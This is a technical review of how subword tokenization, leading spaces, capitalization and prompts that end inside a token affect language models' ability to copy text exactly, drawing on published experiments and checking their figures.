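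Splitting a word changes the model's representation of some words much more than others. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, compared the vector at the end of a split word with the vector for the intact word near the end of Llama2-7B, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.94 for "folder" cut after "fo", but 0.51 for "food" cut at the same place. The most probable next token was the same for the split and intact forms 78% of the time among the fifth of words with the highest scores, against 24% in the lowest fifth.

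In one of their examples, the model continued "advanced" sensibly, with words such as "technology", when the word was split as (ad, vanced). When it was split as (advance, d), the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter also traced the cause by copying parts of the computation from a successful split into a failed one. Attention in layer 1 (counting from zero) sends a weak signal specific to the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. They found this two-stage structure in twelve models from eight families, though it took more layers in some than in others.

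Even when text was split into single characters, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) could read between 51% and 97% of the original tokens from the internal vectors of three instruction-tuned models, depending on the model and test (*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*). Blocking attention among the letters of each token in the early layers made recovery much worse. The researchers did not identify which heads were responsible.

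### What a route through meaning can rescue

Word assembly can help a model match a word that the source and the copy split differently. If the word is one token in the source and three in the copy, the vectors at the end of each version can still be similar, and a head that compares them can find the corresponding position in the source. This helps once the copy has completed the word. For example, after the copy produces (␣, b, a, n), an assembled "␣ban" might match the source even though the last token, "n", matches nothing there.

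Concept heads also carry information that the model can express in other tokens. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the output of these heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7b translated the Spanish word into Chinese. A representation that works across languages should also work when a leading space or a capital letter changes a word's tokens.

That independence from form is also the weakness, because a representation of meaning alone does not record whether the source had "colour" or "color", or which of two synonyms it used. In a related result, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) found that the information concept heads read from a word was better for relations of meaning, such as capital cities, while the information token heads read was better for changes of form, such as "quick" to "quickly".

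The position that concept heads attend to may also hold little information about spelling. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to identify the current and preceding tokens from a model's internal vectors. The classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word, but not at other tokens. The model seems to replace information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word. The way a word is split can also be arbitrary. For example, Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into (␣Hawai, i), but needs four tokens for the same word in lower case.

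A model may still be able to recover a word's spelling from a vector when a classifier cannot. Kaplan and colleagues took the single vector at the end of a multi-token word and inserted it into a prompt asking Llama2-7B to repeat the word. With vectors from the best layers, the model produced all the original tokens in 64% of cases. It can evidently spell many familiar words once it has identified them. But it could not repeat 22.6% of the words correctly with a vector from any layer.

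Models are least likely to have stored rare surnames, serial numbers and made-up variable names as whole words, and these are also the strings people most often need copied exactly. To copy them, a model relies mainly on token heads, so it depends largely on the source and the copy having the same tokens.

A forced cut is harder still, because the copied text stops partway through a word. The model would have to identify "ban" from "␣ba" and the surrounding text, then produce only the missing "n". It may already have some of the mechanisms this requires. In the token-erasure paper, Feucht and colleagues describe earlier work that found neurons in late layers that turn words back into tokens. One such neuron might respond to "␣st" and promote "rag" on the way to "straggler". Ordinary training includes the step from "␣st" to "rag", but not the step from the "a" in "␣ba" to "n".

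### How firmly this explains boundary errors

No published experiment appears to test induction heads directly on a source and a copy in which the same text is split into different tokens. The mechanism is well supported, and the failed match follows from it, but the claim that this failure causes copy errors at token boundaries is an inference.

The closest evidence in a larger model comes from *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), which examined the main induction heads of Llama-2-7b on pairs of passages that repeat a phrase. The heads were most active when the two matched in surface form. This is consistent with heads that depend on form, but the passages differed in word order, not in where the text was split into tokens.

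Errors at a forced token boundary could come from a failed match, from what the model learned in training, or from both. A model that has learned that "n" never follows "a" as a separate token would assign "n" a low probability at such a boundary, even if its attention heads found the right place in the source.

Splitting the source in the same unusual way as the copy would help separate them. If the source contains (␣, b, a, n), an induction head can match "a" and promote "n", while the resistance from training stays the same. Chatzi and colleagues saw models reuse their own non-canonical splits in this way, but did not examine attention heads. A proper test would also need to disable the token induction heads and check whether the advantage disappears.

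## Copies with different leading whitespace or casing

Most copies in running prose use the same tokens as the source because BPE always splits a word the same way when it has a space on each side, as Zheng and colleagues note. The tokens change when the copy starts a line, follows a quotation mark or a bracket, or gains a capital letter. Both tokenizations are then canonical, and training includes plenty of examples of each, so the model has not learned to avoid either one. It still has to convert one set of tokens to the other, which an induction head that repeats tokens cannot do by itself.

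### How many forms a word has

In cl100k, a vocabulary OpenAI released in 2022, "␣together" is a single token, but the same word without the space becomes (to, gether). Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, counted 5,178 words in cl100k that are a single token in one form and split in the other. The split form has two tokens in 89% of these cases and more in the rest.

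Other words are single tokens in up to six forms: lower case, title case and full capitals, each with and without a leading space. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 as single tokens, in 4.2 forms each on average, and 771 in all six. Land and Meister point out that the model learns each form's vector only from that form's occurrences, so the rarer forms of a common word can get as little training as a rare string.

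*On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) treats pairs such as "now" and "Now" as near duplicates and defines a map from all forms of a word to one shared symbol. To copy "␣ban" as "ban", a model needs something like this map and a way to select the form that fits the new position. A map between single tokens is not enough for "together", which is one token with a leading space ("␣together") but two without it ("to" and "gether").

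### Question answering with BART and T5

The clearest measurements come from Sun, Qi and colleagues (2022). *Tokenization Consistency Matters for Generative Models on Extractive NLP Tasks* studied BART and T5, which are an older type of model in which an encoder reads the input and a separate decoder writes the output. The models were tested on extractive question answering, where the right answer to a question is always a span of the passage provided.

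BART's tokenizer encodes "1912" as one token after a space, but as two tokens, "19" and "12", without one. Training software usually encodes the answer on its own, with no space before it. BART therefore receives "␣1912" in the passage but learns to output "19" and then "12" instead of copying the token. Sun and colleagues compare this conversion to paraphrasing.

They counted how often the answer's tokens do not occur in the tokenized passage:

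| Dataset | BART | BART, with a space added before the answer | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Natural Questions | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| NewsQA | 85.0% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchQA | 68.2% | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| BioASQ | 83.6% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| TextbookQA | 96.9% | 22.0% | 21.8% |
| DuoRC | 85.3% | 27.8% | 27.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95.1% | 72.7% | 72.8% |

A single leading space accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two tokenizers. When the answer includes that space, BART's figure is close to T5's on every dataset except NewsQA. The rest must have other causes. Sun and colleagues mention numbers and punctuation but do not explain why TriviaQA's figure stays above 70%.

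Their fix is to find the answer's characters in the passage, look up the tokens that cover them, and use those tokens as the training target. The target for "1912" becomes "␣1912". This requires no new tokenizer or pretraining, and a program can strip the extra space from the output.

To test the fix, they fine-tuned the base version of BART with and without it on three datasets, with three random seeds each. They then tested each model on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and on seven others. The F1 score gives partial credit when the predicted and correct answers share words.

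| Training data | F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the seven others |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.5 → 88.5 | 47.8 → 49.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.5 → 76.6 | 44.5 → 47.8 |
| NewsQA | 65.0 → 65.6 | 54.9 → 55.7 |

(The abstract describes the SQuAD model's average gain as one over eight datasets, but 47.8 and 49.5 are the averages without SQuAD. The NewsQA averages here are recalculated on the same basis, because the published ones include NewsQA itself.)

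With consistent tokens, BART also learned faster, gave the correct answers higher probability, and produced fewer answers that did not occur in the passage, such as "Dorfos" where the passage had "Doritos".

These gains are modest. BART reached 87.5 on SQuAD even though 96% of its training answers did not match the passage, so it evidently learned most of the conversion during fine-tuning. The average gains are larger on unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that the learned conversion works less well on new text. A few scores fell, however, including the SQuAD model's score on DuoRC, which dropped from 53.2 to 52.8.

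Sun and colleagues trained only two versions of BART and did not train a third on answers with just a space added. On SQuAD the space removes nearly all of the mismatch, so it might bring most of the gain. They also tested only fine-tuning and only English. They leave open whether consistent tokens matter for in-context learning, which is much closer to how people now ask models to copy text because the examples are in the prompt and the model's weights do not change.

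### The space that SentencePiece adds

T5's figures are low because its tokenizer library, SentencePiece, adds a space by default to the start of any text it encodes. It therefore encodes a lone "1912" as "␣1912", the form the number usually takes in a passage.

Adding a leading space by default has side effects when software encodes a text in several pieces. Mistral AI's *Boundaries and Token Healing* describes one with the company's first tokenizer, used for Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.2 and Mixtral 8x7B v0.1. The software encodes each user message and the markers around it separately from the reply, then joins the results, so that the end of a marker can't merge with the first letters of the reply. But each call to the tokenizer adds a space, so the reply always begins with one.

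The added space often makes copying easier. If the reply opens with a word from the middle of a sentence, the model can reuse "␣ban" as it is. But the space doesn't affect words later in the reply, and after an opening quotation mark the canonical token is still "ban".

With default settings, a SentencePiece tokenizer adds a space to the start of its input, which can create a mismatch. If the source has the word "ban" directly after a quotation mark, its token there is "ban", but encoding the word alone gives "␣ban". A program that encodes the quotation mark and the word separately and then joins the results can even put a space between them. Finding out which tokens a model receives therefore requires encoding the whole text, not the word by itself.

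### Edits that leave the text unchanged

The evidence is less direct for decoder-only models, which use one network to both process the input and generate the output. Most current models are of this type. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) gave news articles with 5% of the content words in brackets to open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models had to replace the bracketed words and leave everything else unchanged.

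In more than 11,000 trials, models of every size sometimes returned the original word in different tokens. Some wrote "February" for "␣February", or (␣, Saturday) for "␣Saturday". Others split a name differently, such as (J, ub, ilee) instead of (Jub, ilee). Ayoobi and colleagues call these *phantom edits*. They think the model treats the new tokens as a new word, and therefore treats the instruction as followed.

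A phantom edit is a failed replacement but mostly a successful copy, because the model has written the same letters in tokens that differ from the source. The exception is whitespace, which Ayoobi and colleagues ignore when they compare words. Their examples include "␣However" turning into a line break followed by "However", which a strict test of copying would count as an error.

Their explanation is also open to doubt. A word in brackets has no space directly before it, so if the model drops the brackets and keeps the word, the canonical token becomes the one with the space. This would also count as a phantom edit, defined as a change of tokens with no change of word, even though the model had left the word as it was.

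Ayoobi and colleagues also masked the alternative tokens and report that the models then often gave a proper replacement. But this would happen under either explanation, since a model that can no longer write the old word has to write something else.

### A separator that disappears

Programs often have to find one string inside another, which raises the same problem in a stricter form. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines a language model that simulates Python programs. The model learns from records of every variable's value after each line of code, and it has to predict these values for new programs.

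In one failure, the program splits the string "a-.-.b" at every "-.". The separator occurs twice in a row, so the correct result is "a", an empty string and "b", but the model gave "a", "-" and "b". The tokenizer encodes "-." alone as a single token. In the longer string, it joins the first full stop to the second hyphen, so the five tokens it produces must be (a, -, .-, ., b), and none of them is "-.". Rahmani concludes that the model cannot locate the separator at the token level.

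The broader results fit this account:

- On CruxEval-O, a set of 800 short programs, strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the model's wrong answers.
- When Rahmani nested five simple functions on numbers, lists, sets or other non-string values, the model got every case right, though there were only ten cases per type.
- With string functions, accuracy fell from 75% for two nested functions to 25% for five.

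Rahmani kept only the string functions that the model could usually apply, with an average accuracy of 95.3% for a single call. If errors were independent, accuracy would be about 91% for two calls and 79% for five. The task evidently gets harder with each step, and Rahmani's explanation is that every change to a string can change how it is split into tokens.

This is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. Strings can also grow longer and stranger with each step. In one test program, the model has to put hyphens between the letters of "qgjucy" and then alternate their case twice. Numbers and single characters stay short, so the data types differ in more than the stability of their tokens.

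Rahmani's other example fits the explanation poorly. The model wrongly reported that "␣B␣" occurs in "␣BaB␣". Here, too, the first token of the pattern is missing from the longer string, so a model that searched for that token would have correctly reported no match.

The closest thing to a test of the cause was Rahmani's rewrite of the programs that had failed. It stored intermediate results in separate variables and replaced some searches with loops that check a string one character at a time. Together, these changes raised accuracy on nested string functions by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The loops can replace only single-character searches, so they could not have helped with "-.". They also lengthen the output, which can exhaust the token limit.

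Rahmani did not vary the segmentation itself and fairly describes the results as "consistent with" a tokenization problem. A direct test would compare separators of equal length, some that keep the same token inside the longer string and some that are tokenized differently there. If the model failed equally often on both, tokenization would not explain the failures.

### Capital letters

A change of case can break up a word much more than a change of spacing. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, list the tokens of the same words in several vocabularies:

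| Text | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | running | running | running |
| RUNNING | RUN, NING | RUNNING | R, UN, NING |
| RuNnInG | Ru, N, n, In, G | Ru, N, n, In, G | Ru, N, n, In, G |
| unbelievably | un, belie, vably | un, bel, iev, ably | un, bel, iev, ably |
| Unbelievably | Un, belie, vably | Un, bel, iev, ably | Un, bel, iev, ably |
| UNBELIEVABLY | UN, BEL, IE, V, AB, LY | UN, BEL, IEV, AB, LY | UN, B, EL, I, EV, AB, LY |

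Capitalizing the first letter of a long word has a limited effect on copying. In all three vocabularies, "unbelievably" and "Unbelievably" differ only in their first token, so after writing "Un" the model can copy the remaining tokens from the source. If the model copies "unbelievably" from a sentence into a heading in all capitals, however, it has to write five to seven tokens, none of which is in the source.

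In a study of attention rather than copying, Dillitzer and colleagues changed the case of the correct answer in question-answering prompts and measured how much attention the model gave that answer just before replying. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, capitals raised the answer's share of attention by about 2 percentage points and alternating case by nearly 3. The researchers argue that the case itself causes the increase, not the larger number of tokens.

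The distinction matters for copying because, if unusual case draws attention by itself, a head might find the right place in the source even when the tokens differ. But several parts of the argument are weak.

They add up the attention on all the tokens of the answer, so a word split into more tokens can receive a larger share even if no single token stands out. To show that the number of tokens does not matter, they compare two prompts with the answer in alternating case. One has 10.8% more tokens than the original and the other 4.4% more, yet attention to the answer rises by similar amounts, 2.44 and 2.75 points. But the answer is written the same way in both prompts, and the difference in token count comes from the surrounding text, which is in capitals in one prompt and lower case in the other. The comparison therefore doesn't test what happens when the answer is split into more tokens.

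Gemma 2 is better evidence for their view. It stores "RUNNING" as one token, yet its attention to capitalized answers still rises as in the other models. However, "RUNNING" is only one word, and the same vocabulary splits "UNBELIEVABLY" into five tokens.

They also report that the effect persists in a group of sentences where neither the number of tokens nor the token IDs change. This cannot be literally true, because a token's ID determines its letters, so "running" and "RUNNING" cannot have the same IDs, and a model given identical tokens would behave identically. If they mean sentences with the same number of tokens, the result suggests that length alone does not explain the effect. Attention in that group still rose by 2.35 points for alternating case, but only 0.54 for capitals.

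One of their side experiments comes closer to copying. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 sentences, each with one marked word, and asked it to name the word that had received its main focus. The model named the marked word 93% of the time when that word was in capitals and the other words were in lower case. When the marked word was in alternating case, the model named it 77% of the time with the other words in lower case, 82% with them unchanged, and only 24% with them in capitals. In the original sentences, it named the word 12.6% of the time. So the model can usually pick a word in alternating case out of ordinary text and write it recognizably. But the score only measures whether the model named the right word. Dillitzer and colleagues do not report whether it kept the unusual capitals, which is where an exact copy is most likely to fail.

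### Allowing or removing the variants

A program that forces a model to copy exactly has to allow for these variants. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes LogitMatch, which forces the model to quote spans of its input. Permitting only the next token of the source would block some valid copies. For example, the tokenizer splits the input "Hello." into (Hello, .), but the model might begin with "Hel" and continue with "lo".

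LogitMatch instead permits every token that agrees with the remaining text. It also has to handle tokens that contain characters from both the quotation and the text around it. The opening quotation mark may share a token with the first letters, as in `"London`, and the last letters may share one with the closing mark, a comma and a line break. The constraint guarantees that the quotation is copied exactly, but the model still has to choose the right span.

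Land and Meister instead change the vocabulary so that fewer variants exist. They put a special marker, written here as |, at both ends of every word, and two adjacent markers represent a space. The text "the␣ban" becomes |the||ban|, and a quotation mark followed by "ban" becomes a quotation mark followed by |ban|. Because "ban" is the same vocabulary entry in both cases, a model can copy it by repeating the token.

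An optional extension does the same for capitals. The encoder writes "Ban" as a title-case code followed by |ban|, and "BAN" as an upper-case code followed by |ban|. It leaves words with irregular capitals, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", unchanged. Land and Meister took both ideas from attempts to reconstruct the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models, but use a different marker scheme.

They trained models with 298 million parameters on the ordinary and the new vocabularies. In English, the new vocabularies lowered the loss by 0.003 to 0.009 bits per byte, from about 0.885. The loss fell by similar amounts in Russian and did not change significantly in Korean. With markers on words, punctuation and digits, texts took about as many tokens as before, so longer sequences do not explain the gain.

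The design does not remove every duplicate. When the vocabulary splits a word, only the first and last pieces have a marker, so the same piece can still have up to four forms. Training can also merge a capital code with the word after it, which brings back a separate token for the capitalized form. The improvement in loss suggests that duplicate entries make a model somewhat worse at prediction, but it is an average over all text, so measuring how much they contribute to copy errors would need a separate test.

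## Copies that start or stop inside a token

A prompt that ends partway through a token causes more trouble than a leading space or a capital letter, because the model can finish the text correctly only with non-canonical tokens. Xu and colleagues call this prompt boundary problem the partial token problem, and other researchers call it tokenization bias. The *bridging token* is the token of the full text that has characters on both sides of the prompt's end, such as "␣ban" when the prompt stops at "␣ba".

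### Two definitions

If a user types the first few characters of a likely continuation, the rest of it should stay likely. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, build their definition on this idea. They take a prompt σ and two continuations that start with the same characters, σ′α and σ′β. The user can type the shared characters σ′ or leave them to the model. Either way, the relative probability of the two continuations should be the same:

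P(σ′α | σ) / P(σ′β | σ) = P(α | σσ′) / P(β | σσ′).

If the two sides differ, the interface between user and model has the prompt boundary problem.

The invented training text gives an extreme case. Let σ′ be "␣ba", α be "n" and β be "d". When the model writes the whole word, "␣ban" is nine times as likely as "␣bad", but once the user has typed "␣ba", the ratio falls to zero.

Hayase and colleagues define the problem through the tokenizer instead. It arises when

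encode(prompt + completion) ≠ encode(prompt) + encode(completion),

where the plus sign joins strings on the left and token sequences on the right. Xu and colleagues also compare joint with separate encoding. A program can run this test without a model, but the result gives no idea of how much harm the cut does.

The two definitions can also disagree about a particular completion. The tokenizer test flags "␣ba" followed by "n" but passes "␣ba" followed by "d", because "␣bad" has the same tokens either way. But the cut also distorts the model's prediction of "d", raising its probability from 10% to 100%. A cut therefore makes some completions too likely and others too unlikely, and a program that tests only the intended completion can miss this.

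The rules of probability give a third check, which needs only two measurements. By the chain rule,

P(σ′α | σ) = P(σ′ | σ) × P(α | σσ′).

The first factor on the right is at most 1, so P(α | σσ′) must be at least as large as P(σ′α | σ). Adding correct characters to the prompt therefore cannot lower the probability of the rest, and if that probability falls, the interface has distorted it.

### A space at the end of the prompt

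Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The token "␣one" had a probability of 0.98, and the model continued with "one-eyed man is king." When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the model continued with "ills of the world are seen".

By the chain rule, the probability of "one" after the space should have been at least 0.98. The measured probability was about two million times lower, even though the extra space was correct.

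The usual advice to leave out trailing spaces works in English, but Hayase and colleagues point out that it does not solve the problem in code or Chinese, where a prompt can end inside a token even without a trailing space.

### Two parts of the gap in "processing"

Llama 3.2 1B's probability of 0.002 for the last letter of "natural language processing" also violates the chain rule. The model gave the token "␣processing" a probability of 0.788 after "natural language", so it should have given "g" at least 0.788 after "natural language processin", about 400 times the measured value.

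Over the whole phrase, the canonical sequence was about 30 million times as likely as the cut one. Most of this ratio comes from the tokens before the "g":

| What the model writes after "natural language" | Canonical sequence | Cut sequence |
|---|---|---|
| "␣processin" | no separate step | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵, as (␣process, in) |
| "g" | no separate step | 0.002 |
| "␣processing" in total | 0.788 | about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

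When a user has already typed "natural language processin", the low probability of (␣process, in) does no direct harm, because those tokens are in the prompt and the model does not have to choose them. The model only has to predict "g", so the relevant factor is about 400 rather than 30 million, which is still enough to ruin the completion.

### Copies that must stop inside a token

The other part of the gap matters when the model has to write "␣processin" and stop there. This can happen when a program has cut a field at a fixed number of characters, or when a linguist wants to quote only the stem of a word. The model must then write the two tokens (␣process, in) where the source has the single token "␣processing". After "natural language", the single token is about 58,000 times as likely as the pair.

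The model also has to make this choice before it writes any letter of the word, because it cannot write "␣processing" and then delete the "g". An induction head makes the full token harder to reject, because it promotes the source token as a whole.

This case doesn't involve a forced cut. If a quotation mark follows "processin", the pieces can be the same ones the tokenizer would produce. The low probability is mostly correct for ordinary text, since people rarely write "processin", and is a problem only because the task calls for an unusual string. The figure of 58,000 comes from plain text with no instruction to stop, so a model asked for a truncated copy may do better. If the source itself is truncated in the same surroundings, the model can repeat the source's tokens.

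The same numbers cause a different error when a program scores text instead of generating it. Vieira and colleagues distinguish the probability of a complete text from the *prefix probability* of a string S, which is the probability that the output begins with S:

prefix probability of S = Σ P(X), over all texts X that begin with S.

Every text that contains "natural language processing" also contains "natural language processin". After "natural language", the string "␣processin" therefore has a prefix probability of at least 0.788. A program that splits "␣processin" into tokens and multiplies their probabilities gets 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ instead. This error matters in psycholinguistics, for example, where researchers use the probability of a stretch of text to predict how long people take to read it, and the stretch may end inside a token.

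### Prompts that mostly escape

Most people who use chatbots in English rarely encounter the problem, because marker tokens separate the user's message from the reply. The reply therefore starts at a real token boundary, even if the message stops mid-word. If someone asks a chat model for the last letter of "ban", the "n" at the start of the reply is canonical. The model still has to work out the letter from a larger token, but nothing in its training makes "n" unlikely there.

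This protection disappears when a developer supplies the first words of the reply and asks the model to continue. Those words come after the marker, so the prompt can again end inside a token.

English prompts that end in a complete word are mostly safe even without markers, because the space before the next word is part of the next token. If a prompt ends in the complete word "␣process", the token boundary after it correctly rules out "processing".

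Punctuation and web addresses are exceptions. Guidance's *The Art of Prompt Design*, from the documentation of a library for controlling model output, describes a vocabulary in which 34 token strings become unlikely when a prompt ends with a colon. The same vocabulary has separate tokens for "http" and "https", so a prompt that ends in "http" makes "s" unlikely. A copy of a secure web address could lose its "s" this way, even though "http" looks like a sensible place to end the prompt.

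Tokens that span several words would remove much of the protection for English. If "␣of␣the" is a single token, a prompt that ends in "␣of" ends with a complete word but could still be partway through a token. Hayase and colleagues note that such tokenizers have the same problem as tokenizers for Chinese and Japanese.

### Where words end inside tokens

Xu and colleagues looked for natural places to stop a prompt that are not token boundaries. They chose Chinese, German and code.

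Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a single token can span more than one word. Hayase and colleagues give the example of 都是, roughly "are all", a single token that combines the words 都 and 是. A prompt that ends after 都 ends with a complete word but inside that token. Xu and colleagues found that up to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese fall inside tokens, depending on the tokenizer, so users who have never heard of tokens could often end a prompt inside one.

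German uses spaces, but it joins nouns and other words into long compounds whose parts don't always end where tokens do. In "Eigelb", the end of "Ei" falls inside the token "igel". This is a less natural place to end a prompt than the end of a Chinese word, but a writer is more likely to pause there when an editor offers suggestions during typing.

In code, a tokenizer often combines several punctuation marks, or a full stop and the name after it, into one token. Hayase and colleagues give the example of ".getElementById", a common function call in web pages. If a programmer types the full stop and waits for a suggestion, the text ends inside that token, even though the full stop is a sensible place to stop in the grammar.

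Code editors make such requests all the time, because they have to complete whatever the programmer has typed so far. *Character Prefix Conditioning* (Jackson, 2025) describes this as a practical problem at Cursor, a code editor company. Simply encoding the typed text and sending it to the model gives wrong completions when the cursor is not at a token boundary.

Programs that force a model's output into a fixed format can create such boundaries too. A program might insert a field name and punctuation, let the model fill in a value, and then insert the next field. Each insertion can end inside a token that the model would otherwise have used, so one output can contain many of these boundaries.

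### The repeat-after-me experiment

Xu and colleagues measured the damage by asking the model to repeat a text, with the start of the copy already in the prompt. The task should be almost trivial, and the right answer is unambiguous because the missing text is in the context.

They built the test from places where a natural boundary falls inside a token. For Chinese, they found word boundaries with Jieba, a program that splits Chinese text into words, and compared them with each model's token boundaries. For code, they stopped inside tokens made of several punctuation marks.

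If T is the bridging token, its text has a part s₁ before the cut and a part s₂ after it. Each test compares two prompts:

- The *word-aligned prompt* includes s₁, so the model has to produce s₂. With 都是, the copy so far ends in 都 and the model must add 是.
- The *token-aligned prompt* stops before s₁, so the model has to produce the whole text of T, 都是.

The word-aligned prompt already contains part of the answer, so a model without the prompt boundary problem should do at least as well on it.

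Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by decoding the model's output and checking whether it covered the missing text, which is s₂ for the word-aligned prompt and all of T for the token-aligned one. Any tokenization of that text counted. They also measured the log probability of the correct next token for each prompt and averaged the difference, which should be zero or positive by the chain rule.

Both measures fell sharply for every model. The last column converts the average difference in log probability into a factor:

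| Text | Model | Accuracy, token-aligned | Accuracy, word-aligned | Correct token less likely by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen3-32B | 93.92% | 15.36% | 1,800 |
| Chinese | Hunyuan-4B | 94.00% | 16.36% | 1,100 |
| German | Qwen3-32B | 89.45% | 16.43% | 740 |
| German | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.39% | 27.08% | 65 |
| German | OLMo 2 7B | 85.18% | 22.41% | 38 |
| German | Gemma 3 4B | 96.62% | 17.79% | 480 |
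| German | Mistral Nemo | 88.99% | 17.83% | 63 |
| Code | Qwen3-32B | 88.48% | 5.05% | 1,900 |
| Code | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.23% | 5.20% | 930 |
| Code | OLMo 2 7B | 99.28% | 6.65% | 940 |
| Code | Gemma 3 4B | 99.56% | 3.95% | 10 |
| Code | Mistral Nemo | 99.76% | 4.96% | 1,000 |

The number of prompts for each of these open models depends on its tokenizer, since each tokenizer puts boundaries in different places. Qwen3-32B had 2,304 prompts in Chinese, 493 in German and 5,223 in code, while Gemma had only 2,325 in code. Small differences between the models' results may therefore reflect different prompts.

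Every word-aligned prompt in the test ends inside a token, so the accuracies measure the effect of such endings, not how often users encounter them. If a quarter of Chinese word boundaries fall inside a token, and accuracy drops by about 79 points at each, the average loss over all word boundaries would be about 20 points. This is a rough upper estimate, because 25% is the highest rate that Xu and colleagues found.

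Xu and colleagues report a drop of 87.60 points for Qwen3-32B on code in their results table, but the model's two accuracies there differ by 83.43 points. A later table gives the same accuracies and a drop of 83.43, so 87.60 is probably a mistake.

### How much probability the models lose

The factors in the table assume natural logarithms. For Qwen3-32B in Chinese, the published difference is −7.49, which gives a factor of about 1,800 (e⁷·⁴⁹). If the logarithms were in base 10, the factor would be about 31 million.

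Natural logarithms fit the individual examples better. The probability of 0.002 for "g" has a natural logarithm of −6.2. After "Hello␣wor", OLMo 2 1B gave "ld" a probability of 0.0005, which has a natural logarithm of −7.6. Most of the published differences for Chinese and code are close to these values.

The paper's descriptions of the loss do not settle whether its logarithms are natural or base 10. It describes the loss as three orders of magnitude in one place, at least two in another and up to four in a third. With natural logarithms, three is about right for Chinese and for most of the code results, but no factor comes near 10,000, and four of the twelve are below 100. Base 10 would fit "at least two", but several differences would then exceed six orders of magnitude, far more than the stated maximum of four.

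Each factor is also a geometric mean, because it comes from an average of logarithms. A few cases with extremely low probabilities can therefore affect it strongly.

Gemma's result on code shows why the two measures need to be read together. Its accuracy fell by 95.6 points, the largest drop in the table, but the correct token became only about ten times less likely. Gemma was almost always right with token-aligned prompts, so the correct token probably still had a probability of around 10% after the cut, though some wrong token was usually more likely. Always taking the most probable token would therefore fail nearly every time, but sampling at random would sometimes succeed. Sampling would help much less for Qwen3-32B on code, because the correct token became about 1,900 times less likely.

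### What the models write instead

The wrong continuations often look reasonable. Xu and colleagues describe several common patterns. Some models add a space, for example before "append" in Python's ".append". Others skip a character, as in the Python name `__init__`, or use different wording with the same meaning.

Each of these errors can bring the output back to a familiar token sequence. Suppose a vocabulary has ".append" as one token and the prompt ends after the full stop. A separate "append" would be non-canonical, but "␣append" gives the model a canonical way to write almost the same text. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the errors well.

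GPT-2 skipped the "d" in "worldwide" when Vieira and colleagues gave it the prompt "Hello, worl", which its tokenizer ends with the two tokens "␣wor" and "l". The most likely next token was "wide", which produced "Hello, worlwide". But the model strongly favours "world" when the prompt's token boundaries aren't fixed. Of all the token sequences that begin a text with "Hello, worl", the one ending in the single token "␣world" has 98.2% of the probability.

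The consequences depend on the text. Python accepts a space between a full stop and "append", so the program still runs although the copy is not exact. A missing underscore in `__init__` is more serious, because Python then treats the function as an ordinary one and does not run it when creating an object. This may not produce an immediate error message. A synonym in a quotation is hard to spot without comparing the quotation with the source.

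Accuracy after a cut was lowest in code, at 4% to 7%, compared with 15% to 27% in Chinese and German. One likely reason is that cutting a punctuation token leaves pieces that are very common tokens. If a vocabulary combines a closing bracket and a colon into one token, a prompt that stops between them ends in an ordinary closing bracket. The training data contains many closing brackets followed by something other than a colon, so training favors the wrong continuation. A piece such as "in" after "␣process" is much rarer in training.

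### The same cuts without a text to copy

Xu and colleagues also tested tasks where the answer was not in the context. For Chinese and German, they used FLORES, a collection of sentences with professional translations. The prompt had an English sentence and the start of its translation. For code, the prompt had an instruction and the start of a program that carried it out. Each model had the same number of test items as in the copying task, which suggests that the researchers cut the texts at the same points.

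Qwen3-32B's accuracies in the two kinds of task were:

| Text | Copying, token-aligned | Translation or coding, token-aligned | Copying, word-aligned | Translation or coding, word-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.92% | 50.95% | 15.36% | 15.97% |
| German | 89.45% | 55.57% | 16.43% | 15.41% |
| Code | 88.48% | 71.02% | 5.05% | 5.20% |

When the prompt ends at a token boundary, models copy text from the context much more accurately than they continue a translation, partly because a sentence has many good translations and the test accepts only one. When the prompt ends inside a token, this advantage disappears, and Qwen3-32B copies text no more accurately than it continues a translation.

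Most of the other models show much the same pattern. Their word-aligned accuracies in the two tasks differ by about five points or less, except for Llama 3.1 8B in German, which scored 27.08% when copying and 18.12% when translating. Over all models, a cut lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 points in Chinese translation, 32 to 49 in German translation and 34 to 71 in code. (The published drops for OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo in German do not match the accuracies beside them, and appear to have been swapped.)

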